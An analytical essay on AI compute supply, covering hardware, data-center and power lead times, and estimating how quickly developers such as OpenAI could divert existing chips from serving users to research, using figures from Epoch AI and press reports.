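# Reallocating existing compute as a fast route around hardware lead times

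## Why hardware takes years to build and what diverting it means

Compute is the computing capacity available for artificial intelligence (AI), measured as the chips in use weighted by their speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. An organization that wants more compute can order new hardware and wait for the factories, buildings and power lines behind it. It can also divert compute, which means putting chips that already run to a new purpose, and this can be far quicker than construction. This matters for AI governance because people who worry about a sudden acceleration of AI progress often count on having advance notice because construction is slow.

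Developers use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. In experiments, researchers train many trial models to learn which designs, data and methods work. The final training run produces the version that the company releases and occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in 2024, on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff and software agents. Largely the same chips can do all three kinds of work, so managers can change the split. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

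### From the fab to a running chip

An AI chip starts in a fab, a semiconductor factory. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and one to two more to ramp up. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said several times that there were no shortcuts, and he expected supply to stay very tight. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* cites figures from the engineering firm Exyte showing that a fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits take longer and crews do not build around the clock. Pressure from customers can shorten the wait somewhat. TSMC moved mass production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 after American clients asked for faster delivery (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2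 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026).

The processor then needs packaging, the step that joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. In 2024 Epoch AI identified packaging and this type of memory as the limits on the output of AI chips. In April 2026 TSMC was building a pilot line for CoPoS, a newer packaging method for very large chips, and expected production "a couple of years later". More capacity for existing methods may well come sooner. On the same call, Wei acknowledged that rising memory prices had softened demand for PCs and smartphones, which suggests that memory is scarce but doesn't show how long new supply will take.

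Buildings are the next source of delay. Large AI data centers now draw at least a gigawatt (GW), which can supply about 750,000 American homes. The sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The one-year figure is a projection by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI, a part of SpaceX), for its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee. A site can start operating well before it reaches a gigawatt, which is why Epoch AI's *AI data centers* can also put the largest projects at under two years from empty land to operation. Epoch's staff date these milestones from satellite images, permits and company statements. When they can see a finished roof but no direct sign of operation, they assume another 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, and longer if cooling or power equipment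 is still missing.

Getting power is often the slowest step, and the published wait times cover both power plants and data centers. Fortune (2026) reports that US power plants that came online in 2025 had spent a median of five years between requesting a grid connection and operating commercially. For data centers, Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* gives an average wait of seven years for a 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* reports that waits have passed eight years in some cases in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States.

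These figures look impossible to square with data centers that open within two years. They come from congested regions, however, and a developer has ways around the queue. It can build elsewhere, accept a provisional connection, or generate its own electricity, though generating equipment has a queue of its own. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* lists two to four years for large gas turbines, one to three for the smaller reciprocating engines, and one to three for large transformers. (Electrical Contractor's range for transformers is two to four.)

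Installation is quick by comparison. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to start earning money after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which collects these statements, assumes 1.5 to 6 months between the sale of a chip and its first use. Technical faults can make the wait longer, as in early 2025, when overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 chips by months after cloud companies had received them.

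These delays overlap, and few buyers face all of them. A company that orders chips from an existing fab does not wait for a new one, and a builder can order transformers before the walls go up. The wait depends mostly on how much compute the buyer wants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* sets this out as a ladder:

| Scale of a developer's compute investment | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
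|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge fab | 4–5 years |

On this estimate, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. The estimate dates from around mid-2025, and its figures are rough. xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days, at a scale that normally takes one to two years, and Epoch accepts that enough money and political will could speed up other projects too. It still expects longer lead times to slow the growth of compute. At the smallest scale, renting takes almost no time because the chips already exist.

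### The warning argument

People who draw comfort from these delays rely on an argument that has four premises when spelled out:

1. Runaway progress in AI requires a large increase in compute.
2. A developer can get a large increase in compute only by adding new hardware.
3. New hardware takes months to years to arrive.
4. Outsiders can see the hardware coming and react before it runs.

If all four premises hold, hardware lead times provide slack, meaning time for observers to notice what is happening and respond. The lead-time figures support the third premise. Half of the fourth also looks sound for large sites, because Epoch AI points out that the huge chillers that keep the chips from overheating are hard to hide, and it uses them to help find and track data centers. Satellite pictures cannot show whether governments would react in time.

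The first premise is the contested one. Better algorithms can substitute for more chips, so researchers use the term "effective compute" for compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new training method halves the arithmetic needed for a given result, effective compute doubles while the number of chips stays the same. In a software-only takeoff, AI systems that do research find better algorithms, which make those systems better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips. This requires no new construction, so hardware lead times provide no slack from the start.

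In a compute-bound takeoff, progress can accelerate only as fast as new hardware is added. The case for expecting this kind of takeoff is that researchers learn whether an algorithm works by testing it, often at considerable scale, so even a research effort with unlimited talent may have to wait for chips. Epoch AI similarly predicts that slower growth in compute would mean fewer or smaller experiments and make new algorithms harder to find. It also observes in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that companies can keep researching and training new models with a fixed amount of compute. The two claims are compatible. Progress can clearly continue on a fixed stock of chips, but whether it could accelerate without more of them is disputed.

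### Where diversion enters

Diversion means moving existing chips from one use or user to another. A developer can move chips from its customers to its researchers, rent a data center from a competitor, or use chips from its parent company's advertising business. A government could order several companies to pool their chips. These options all count against the second premise. They let the developer increase its compute even if the third premise is true and every new fab still takes two to three years to build.

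So the warning argument can fail even if the software-only story is wrong and better algorithms depend on experiments that need chips. A developer short of chips for experiments could still speed up for a while without new construction by diverting chips from other uses. Epoch's essay on lead times allows for this. Its forecast of a slowdown applies to a developer's total stock of compute, and the essay adds that developers may keep increasing the compute in their training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of that stock.

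Unlike building hardware, diverting it adds no chips, so any compute one use gains must come from another. A developer can also make a given transfer only once.

A developer also cannot redirect every chip that runs its models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google host models by OpenAI and by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, on their cloud services. Epoch AI notes that the developers may lack operational control over that capacity and so be unable to turn it over to research. Microsoft's capacity for hosting OpenAI's models may have equaled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet at the end of 2025, and Epoch leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Epoch does count hosted capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it itself, and that capacity made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total.

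### The stock that exists

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s (H100e), but it gives no range for that figure. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the institute counts chips using company earnings reports and disclosures, analysts' work and press reports. The count covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch AI converts each type of chip into H100e by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion per second.

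Chips take time to go into service after they are sold, so Epoch estimates the operating stock by assuming that all chips sold by some earlier date are now running. A delay of one quarter gives about 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, and a delay of two quarters gives 12 million. The estimates differ mostly because sales were growing so fast that a single quarter's deliveries made up a fifth of everything ever sold. Applying the same delay to every chip can also undercount what is running if some chips go into service at once while others sit in storage for a year.

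The five developers with the most compute used these amounts, according to Epoch AI:

| Developer | Median, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power capacity given in an OpenAI memo |
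| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's statements about its own sites |

"Used" here means available to the developer, whether owned, rented or allotted by a parent company. Epoch does not model how many of these chips are idle at a given moment.

The estimate of OpenAI's compute is among the firmest. The company disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending and the market price of renting a chip by the hour, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

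Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's compute starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. Epoch multiplies that by about 865 H100e per megawatt. This rate accounts for Anthropic's many Amazon Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest. The 1.4 GW figure is questionable because it comes from a rival. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was also about 42% of OpenAI's, not the roughly three-quarters that the power figures would suggest. Cheaper chips, or growth concentrated late in the year, could explain the difference.

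The uncertain step in estimating compute for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs is working out each lab's share of its parent company's chips. Google owned about 5.0 million H100e. Epoch assumes that 69% of those chips were running and that 46% of the running chips served DeepMind, which gives 1.58 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but DeepMind's share of each half is mostly guesswork. Epoch estimates that Meta's AI lab used a little over half of the company's running chips, and calls that estimate "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate because nearly all its chips were in two Colossus data centers that SpaceX has described in public filings. Epoch's methodology page now gives a median of 635,000 H100e for SpaceXAI, slightly above the 615,000 in the announcement.

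The five medians sum to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the operating stock if 16 million H100e were running and 51% if 12 million were, so others were using between 6 and 10 million H100e. Epoch does not attempt a full breakdown of the remainder. It probably includes smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, systems that recommend posts and advertisements, and AI for images, biology and robotics. The location of the chips also limits how much compute any one government could reach. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

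### Measuring a diversion in months

To compare a diversion with construction, it helps to express the gain as time. Let a developer's compute grow by a factor g each year, so that after t years ordinary growth has multiplied it by gᵗ. A diversion multiplies the compute available for some purpose by k, the gain factor, which is compute after the diversion divided by compute before it. The time equivalent is the t at which ordinary growth would have produced the same gain:

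gᵗ = k, and therefore t = ln k / ln g.

The best-documented value of g is OpenAI's. Its power capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so its compute grew faster, from about 103,000 H100e to 386,000 and then 1.74 million, according to Epoch AI's estimates. That is a seventeenfold rise in two years, or about fourfold a year. With g = 4, a diversion that doubles compute is equivalent to ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5 years of growth, or six months. Tripling compute is equivalent to nine and a half months of growth, and a tenfold gain to about 20 months.

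The six-month figure depends on g, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's alternative calculation, based on cloud spending, puts OpenAI at 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. That 3.2-fold growth makes a doubling worth seven months. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, which makes a doubling worth seven and a half months. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, growth in the stock should settle toward the same rate, and a doubling would then be worth nine months.

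If lead times lengthen and hold back construction, as Epoch expects, growth will slow and the same diversion of chips will save a developer more months than it would have in 2025.

The time equivalent of a diversion can be much shorter than the lead time of the construction it replaces. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in 2025, so a diversion that doubles its compute has a time equivalent of six months at that rate. But that growth came from capacity that OpenAI and its suppliers had arranged earlier. A developer that wants a doubling on top of what it has already ordered would have to wait for a data center to be built, which at this scale takes one to three years or more.

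The choice of purpose also changes k. If a developer splits its chips evenly between research and customers and then stops serving the customers, its research compute doubles while its total compute stays the same. The same number of added chips would give a larger k to a developer that starts with fewer. The formula applies to a single jump, after which growth continues at the old rate from a higher level, provided the developer can keep the chips. It would lose the gain if a lease ended or if customers wanted their service back.

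Most importantly, the formula measures the quantity of chips but not their usefulness. H100e counts peak arithmetic speed, while real work also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Even for modern AI chips, arithmetic speed can be a poor guide to usefulness. Epoch AI found that over one recent year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. For diverted chips, H100e can easily overstate usefulness instead, because the chips were installed for a different job. In synchronous training, all the chips exchange results at each step, so the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the whole run. Old chips, or chips scattered over distant sites, may therefore add far less to a final training run than their H100e total suggests, even if they work well for inference or small experiments.

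## How OpenAI moves chips between users, experiments and training runs

The simplest way to reallocate compute is for a company to move its own chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI is the best case to measure because journalists have obtained several sets of its financial figures, and because it shut down a well-known product in 2026, citing demand for compute.

### Research and inference

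OpenAI owned few AI chips in 2024 and rented the rest, so its cloud bills are a fair record of how it used them. Epoch AI reconstructed that year's split from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch guessed that this meant two years, so it estimated the full research cost for 2024 at $2 billion. It then added training and research together, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them, and got $5 billion for research compute in the broad sense, or 74% of the total.

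The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. The guess that OpenAI spread the cost over two years has only a modest effect on the result. Over three years, research would have taken 77%.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, put OpenAI's 2025 spending at $8.3 billion for research compute and about $8.8 billion for inference. They derived the inference figure from OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33%, which leaves two-thirds of revenue as the cost of running the models. On these figures, OpenAI's inference spending grew nearly fivefold in a year, while its research compute spending grew by two-thirds.

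The even split is approximate. When dividing up staff costs elsewhere in the same essay, Sevilla and his co-authors assume that inference takes 40% of compute. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* describes leaked accounts that also suggest a somewhat larger share for research. They put all research and development spending, including salaries, at $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier. If all of that money bought compute, research took about 55% of the total. The accounts are harder to use for inference. They show a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, but Sevilla and his co-authors suspect that OpenAI booked the cost of serving free users under sales and marketing, at least in the first half of the year. These figures are all consistent with a research share between 49% and 60%.

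A handful of executives decide how OpenAI splits its compute. Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026) summarizes a September 2026 interview in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called allocating compute the company's hardest problem. He said he leaves the division of research compute to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Ten current and former employees told the newspaper that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People who worked on other things often had their requests refused or received too little compute to test their ideas.

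Chen rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still took "the majority of our compute and investment". That is hard to reconcile with an even split between research and users, unless he meant only the research budget. A shift between research teams leaves total research compute unchanged, but it does show that OpenAI can quickly redirect chips within research when it is worried about a competitor.

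### The small share of final training runs

Final training runs take up little of the research budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of models that it released or announced between roughly the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. Most of that went to GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 directly from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the middle of each range gives $400–500 million. For the smaller models, Epoch estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that into dollars.

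Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, asked whether OpenAI was unusual. They looked at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had just listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their research compute spending in the listing documents. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs separately and calculate its share of research compute spending.

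| Developer | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The conversion from arithmetic to money uses one equation:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. For most models, Denain and Wu used the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, 989 trillion operations per second. They assumed 15–35% utilization for the main phase of training. A run of 10²⁴ operations at 25% utilization would need about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices, utilizations and, where a company had disclosed too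 little, amounts of training. They also matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later, because a company pays to develop a model some months before releasing it.

MiniMax's higher share comes largely from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is slightly too low, because it excludes the video models' final runs but still counts the research behind them in the total. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed figure leaves out hardware it owned. The three companies may therefore differ less than the table suggests, but final runs clearly take a minority of research compute at all of them. The OpenAI estimate covers only 2024.

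### Moving every serving chip to research

If OpenAI had stopped serving customers and given all its chips to research, research compute would have risen from $5 billion to $6.8 billion a year on the 2024 split, a gain factor k of about 1.4. On the 2025 split, it would have risen from $8.3 billion to $17.1 billion, a k of about 2. At OpenAI's fourfold yearly growth in compute, the time equivalent is just under three months for the 2024 gain and about six months for the 2025 gain. If research already had 60% of the compute in 2025, that year's k falls to 1.7 and its time equivalent to a little over four months.

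The success of OpenAI's product increased the potential gain from moving chips from serving users to research. In 2024 OpenAI had few serving chips relative to its research chips, but a year later it had about as many of each. A developer whose customer base grows faster than its research effort thus builds up a reserve of serving chips that it could later divert to research.

A doubling is arguably worth more months than the fourfold rate implies, because that rate describes OpenAI's whole fleet, and research compute grew more slowly as inference absorbed much of the increase. Together, the growth of the fleet and of spending imply that each dollar bought roughly 1.6 times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024. If so, research compute grew by a factor of about 2.7, and a doubling would be worth about nine months of research growth. This estimate is rough because it compares chips at the end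 of each year with spending during the year.

### Putting all research into one training run

If final runs used $0.5 billion of a $5 billion research budget, putting the whole budget into a single final run would give that run ten times as much compute. At fourfold annual growth, a k of 10 corresponds to about 20 months. In theory, this is a larger gain than the serving fleet could provide, and no customer would lose service.

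Most of this gain would disappear in practice. The other nine-tenths of the budget goes to synthetic data that the final model may learn from and to the experiments that make a large run worth doing, including smaller trial runs that prepare for it (derisking runs). A developer that cancelled all this would have ten times the compute for its large run but know much less about how to use it. If the run failed because of a fault that a small trial would have exposed, the developer would have wasted a year's budget.

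The tenfold figure also compares a year's spending with a run that lasts only part of a year. Judging by the growth of its fleet, OpenAI had perhaps 200,000 H100e in mid-2024, of which research would have used about 150,000. GPT-4.5 was already training on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at about that time, so OpenAI could have made the run one and a half to four times as large by using every research chip. To get the rest of the tenfold gain, it would have had to keep the run going for most of a year, which is too slow for a developer that needs to scale up quickly.

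Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs fail, and while researchers look for errors, whereas engineers work hard to keep every chip busy during a final run. The shares they report are of spending, so they overstate how much of the arithmetic goes into experiments. If experiments achieved half the utilization of final runs, OpenAI's research as a whole performed fewer than six times as many operations as its final runs, instead of ten. One enormous run could in principle recover the idle time, but only if engineers kept a far larger cluster as busy as the old one.

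*OpenAI总裁* (卜), a Chinese-language report on an interview with Brockman, quotes him as saying that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, was the company's first to train on more than 100,000 chips. He called handling that much compute a real feat of engineering. Even if each of Astra's chips had the computing power of two or three H100s, the run used well under a fifth of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

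Some of the gain is real, however. A developer that has just finished a year of experiments keeps what it learned, and could reasonably postpone the next round to make its next model larger. The disadvantage would come later, when it designed the model after that. A company behind the frontier can postpone experiments more easily, because it can copy methods that others have already tested. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found mixed evidence. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits the idea, as does Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from. Z.ai was also behind the frontier, yet it divided its budget much as OpenAI did.

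### The closure of Sora

OpenAI has publicly diverted computing power from at least one product, its video generator Sora. It launched a second version on 30 September 2025, along with an app for making and sharing clips (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. By January 2026 downloads had fallen by 45%, and on 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close the app, the website and the programming interface (API) through which other companies' software used the model (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026).

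OpenAI said it was closing Sora because demand for compute was growing and it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs (CNN, 2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, described "hard choices" about where to use the company's capacity, according to City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens*. The closure also ended a deal with Disney, which had licensed more than 200 characters for use in Sora videos and agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands. Disney's executives learned of the decision about an hour before the public did, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in *El abrupto final de Sora*, an article in the Chilean newspaper La Tercera.

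It is less certain where the chips went. Futurism's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, which also relays the Journal's reporting, says OpenAI wanted the compute to power coding and business products based on a coming model code-named Spud. The Decoder also says the compute was for coding tools and enterprise customers. According to La Tercera, OpenAI needed the resources to finish Spud itself and had already reassigned the servers. These are different uses, since finishing a model is research and running it for customers is inference. On the day of the announcement, Axios cited a report that OpenAI had completed Spud's initial development, so much of the capacity more likely went to serving the model. OpenAI has published no figures. The Sora team continued to research simulating the physical world for robotics, so it presumably kept some compute.

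Closing Sora freed little compute in any case. By the time it closed, Sora was costing OpenAI an estimated $1 million a day, according to La Tercera. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 21,000 H100s, or just over 1% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If all of them had gone to research, research compute would have grown by 2 to 3%, or about a week of ordinary growth. Sora had been more expensive at its peak. Sevilla and colleagues estimated from the number of videos and the API price that serving Sora 2 cost about $250 million in its first months, which was still under 3% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025.

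OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says that the web and app versions closed on 26 April 2026 and that the API's closing date is 24 September. Ordinary users had 33 days' notice, and developers who had built Sora into their own products had six months. These periods reflect how long a company thinks it should give customers to save their videos or rebuild their software, not how long it takes to load a different model onto a server. An AI company under enough pressure could shorten both, though this would damage its reputation and might lead to lawsuits. OpenAI could also have begun moving chips before the app closed, since use had fallen and there was less to serve.

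Even the longer period is far shorter than the lead time of a large data center. The closure may also be temporary. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes it as part of wider cuts to "side projects" that used many servers, and reports that OpenAI has since made plans to bring Sora back.

### When users took chips from research

OpenAI has also moved chips from research to serving users. In March 2025 a new image generator in ChatGPT went viral, and OpenAI did not have the compute to keep up. In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, Brockman later said that the company had taken "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand, and described this as "sacrificing the future for the present". He gave no quantities or dates for the transfer, but since its purpose was to meet a sudden rush of users, it must have happened fast enough to help them.

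This episode is better evidence than Sora that chips can move between research and service, because Brockman said where the chips came from and where they went. It also suggests that a developer short of compute will not necessarily favor its researchers. OpenAI favored service over research in 2025, and the accounts for that year show inference growing much faster than research.

Demand still exceeded supply in September 2026. *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription while it added capacity, after Astra's release strained its systems. It did this even though it had expanded its compute 9.5-fold since 2023. Pausing sign-ups is a third way to handle a shortage, besides taking chips from research and shutting down an old product.

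### What serving chips can do for a researcher

A gain factor of 2 is correct only if a serving chip is as useful for research as the chips researchers already have, which depends on the job.

When a developer serves a model, it loads a complete copy onto a small group of chips, often a single server or rack. Each copy handles its own requests and doesn't need to communicate with the others, so a fleet can consist of thousands of these groups in many places. Any research task that also splits into separate requests can run on this fleet almost unchanged.

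The easiest way to use serving chips for research is to run AI agents on them, because an agent that writes code for an OpenAI researcher uses the hardware in much the same way as one that writes code for a paying customer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and their use is growing faster than other teams' use. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports the company's own measure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. To turn the serving fleet over to these agents, OpenAI would need to change little more than who may send requests.

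More agents do not bring proportionally more progress, though. OpenAI says its researchers are writing more code and running more experiments, but it expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest because other bottlenecks remain. The experiments that agents propose also need chips. If a developer used all its diverted chips to run agents, the agents would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

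Generating synthetic data suits the serving fleet equally well. A model writes solutions, explanations or conversations, a program or another model discards the bad ones, and researchers train a later model on the rest. Each piece of text is generated independently, so it matters little if one server finishes an hour after another.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing on tasks with a score, mixes both kinds of work. One round goes as follows:

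1. Many copies of the model attempt a set of problems, usually several times each.
2. A checker scores the answers, for instance by running the code or comparing a result with the known solution.
3. A training cluster adjusts the model so that answers like the successful ones become more likely.
4. The cluster sends the updated model to the machines that generate answers, and the next round begins.

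The first step is inference, which serving chips can do. The third is training, which needs a tightly connected cluster, though that cluster can be much smaller than the whole system. The serving chips only need to send answers to the training cluster and receive new versions of the model. If the updates arrive slowly, the serving chips generate answers with an outdated version, which makes those answers less useful.

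How many chips this could absorb depends on how much of the work is generating answers. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning inference-heavy but do not measure that share. They assume a lower utilization for it than for other training, but only loosely, using 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Training on a token, the fragment of a word that a language model reads and writes, takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the developer trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. But if generation runs at 5% of a chip's peak speed and training at 25%, generation takes about 63% of the chip-hours, or 77% if the developer discards half of the answers before training. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how a process can spend most of its time on inference even though training does more arithmetic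 per token.

The serving fleet helps least with a large final training run. Synchronous training needs more memory than serving because each chip must hold the intermediate values used to calculate corrections to the model. It also needs far faster links because the chips constantly exchange results, and chips in separate buildings with ordinary connections would spend much of their time waiting. The H800 shows the problem on a small scale. It has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links, and Denain and Wu assumed lower utilization for that reason alone. Some serving chips are in large, well-connected clusters, especially where a developer installed them for training and later used them to serve users. Those chips could go back to training without much loss.

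So the doubling on the 2025 split is close to a real doubling for agents, synthetic data and the practice phase of reinforcement learning, and probably also for experiments that fit on one server or rack. The gain for the final training run could be much smaller.

### Why developers keep so many chips for serving

The size of the serving fleet depends partly on economics. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer should use comparable amounts of compute to train a model and to run it. The essay starts with an early figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of that time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, each of which took about three times as much compute as a generated token. Training a model and serving users for a year therefore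 took similar amounts of compute, which looks like a coincidence.

Developers can partly trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. They can train a small model for longer, so that it performs like a larger one but needs less compute to run. Or they can use less compute for training and more for each question, for example by having the model produce many answers and picking the best. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded in a 2023 review that each such technique cuts compute roughly tenfold on one side and raises it somewhat more than tenfold on the other.

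Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it uses ten times as much for training, it can cut inference compute tenfold with no loss of quality, and its total compute falls from 101 units to 20. It should shift compute from inference to training until the two use about the same amount.

The general rule allows for unequal exchange rates. Let multiplying training compute by 10^β allow the developer to divide inference compute by 10^α. If T is the training budget and I the inference budget, the total cost after a shift of size t is

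T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt).

At the split that needs the least total compute, a tiny shift in either direction leaves the total almost unchanged, so the derivative at t = 0 must be zero. This gives βT = αI, so training should get α/(α + β) of the total. If a tenfold increase in training cuts inference by a factor of 100 (β = 1, α = 2), training should get two-thirds. An even split of 300 units is then wasteful, because a small shift toward training gives the same performance with 283 units. The same shift starting from 200 units for training and 100 for inference raises the total to 315.

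The rule also limits how much a developer can gain by moving all its inference compute to training. Training compute grows by a factor of k = (T + I)/T, which equals 1 + β/α at the split that minimizes total compute. With an even exchange rate, k is 2. If the rate is twice as favorable to training, k is 1.5, and if it is half as favorable, k is 3. If compute grows fourfold annually, a k of 1.5 is equivalent to three and a half months of growth, and a k of 3 to nine and a half months. For k to reach 10, inference would have to use nine times as much compute as training, and Epoch AI thinks the evidence is against exchange rates anywhere near that lopsided.

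OpenAI's even split in 2025 matches the argument partly by accident, because the argument concerns the compute that goes into training a model, and most of OpenAI's research half goes to experiments. In 2024 the company spent 3.6 times as much on inference as on final training runs. The essay lists further reasons for caution. The known techniques may run out, in which case a developer with enormous demand would spend mostly on inference because it had no way left to economize. Developers also have to guess the demand for a model before they train it.

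### The price of cutting service

A developer that moves chips from serving users to research loses the revenue they earned but still pays rent on them. OpenAI earned $13.1 billion in 2025 from about $8.8 billion of inference compute, so each dollar of compute it moved to research would have cost it about $1.50 in lost sales. Renting more chips would have been cheaper, if any were available. Cutting off paying customers therefore makes commercial sense only when a developer can't get more compute at anything near the usual price, or when it values a few months' lead in research very highly.

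OpenAI would give up much less by taking compute only from users who pay nothing. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its 2025 inference bill on paying users, which leaves around $4 billion for free users. Moving only that part to research would have given a k of about 1.5, worth three and a half months. OpenAI would have lost almost no revenue at first, but it would have lost its main form of advertising and the chance to sell ads to hundreds of millions of people. Brockman calls ChatGPT's billion users an "investment" that will pay off as models improve, according to 卜.

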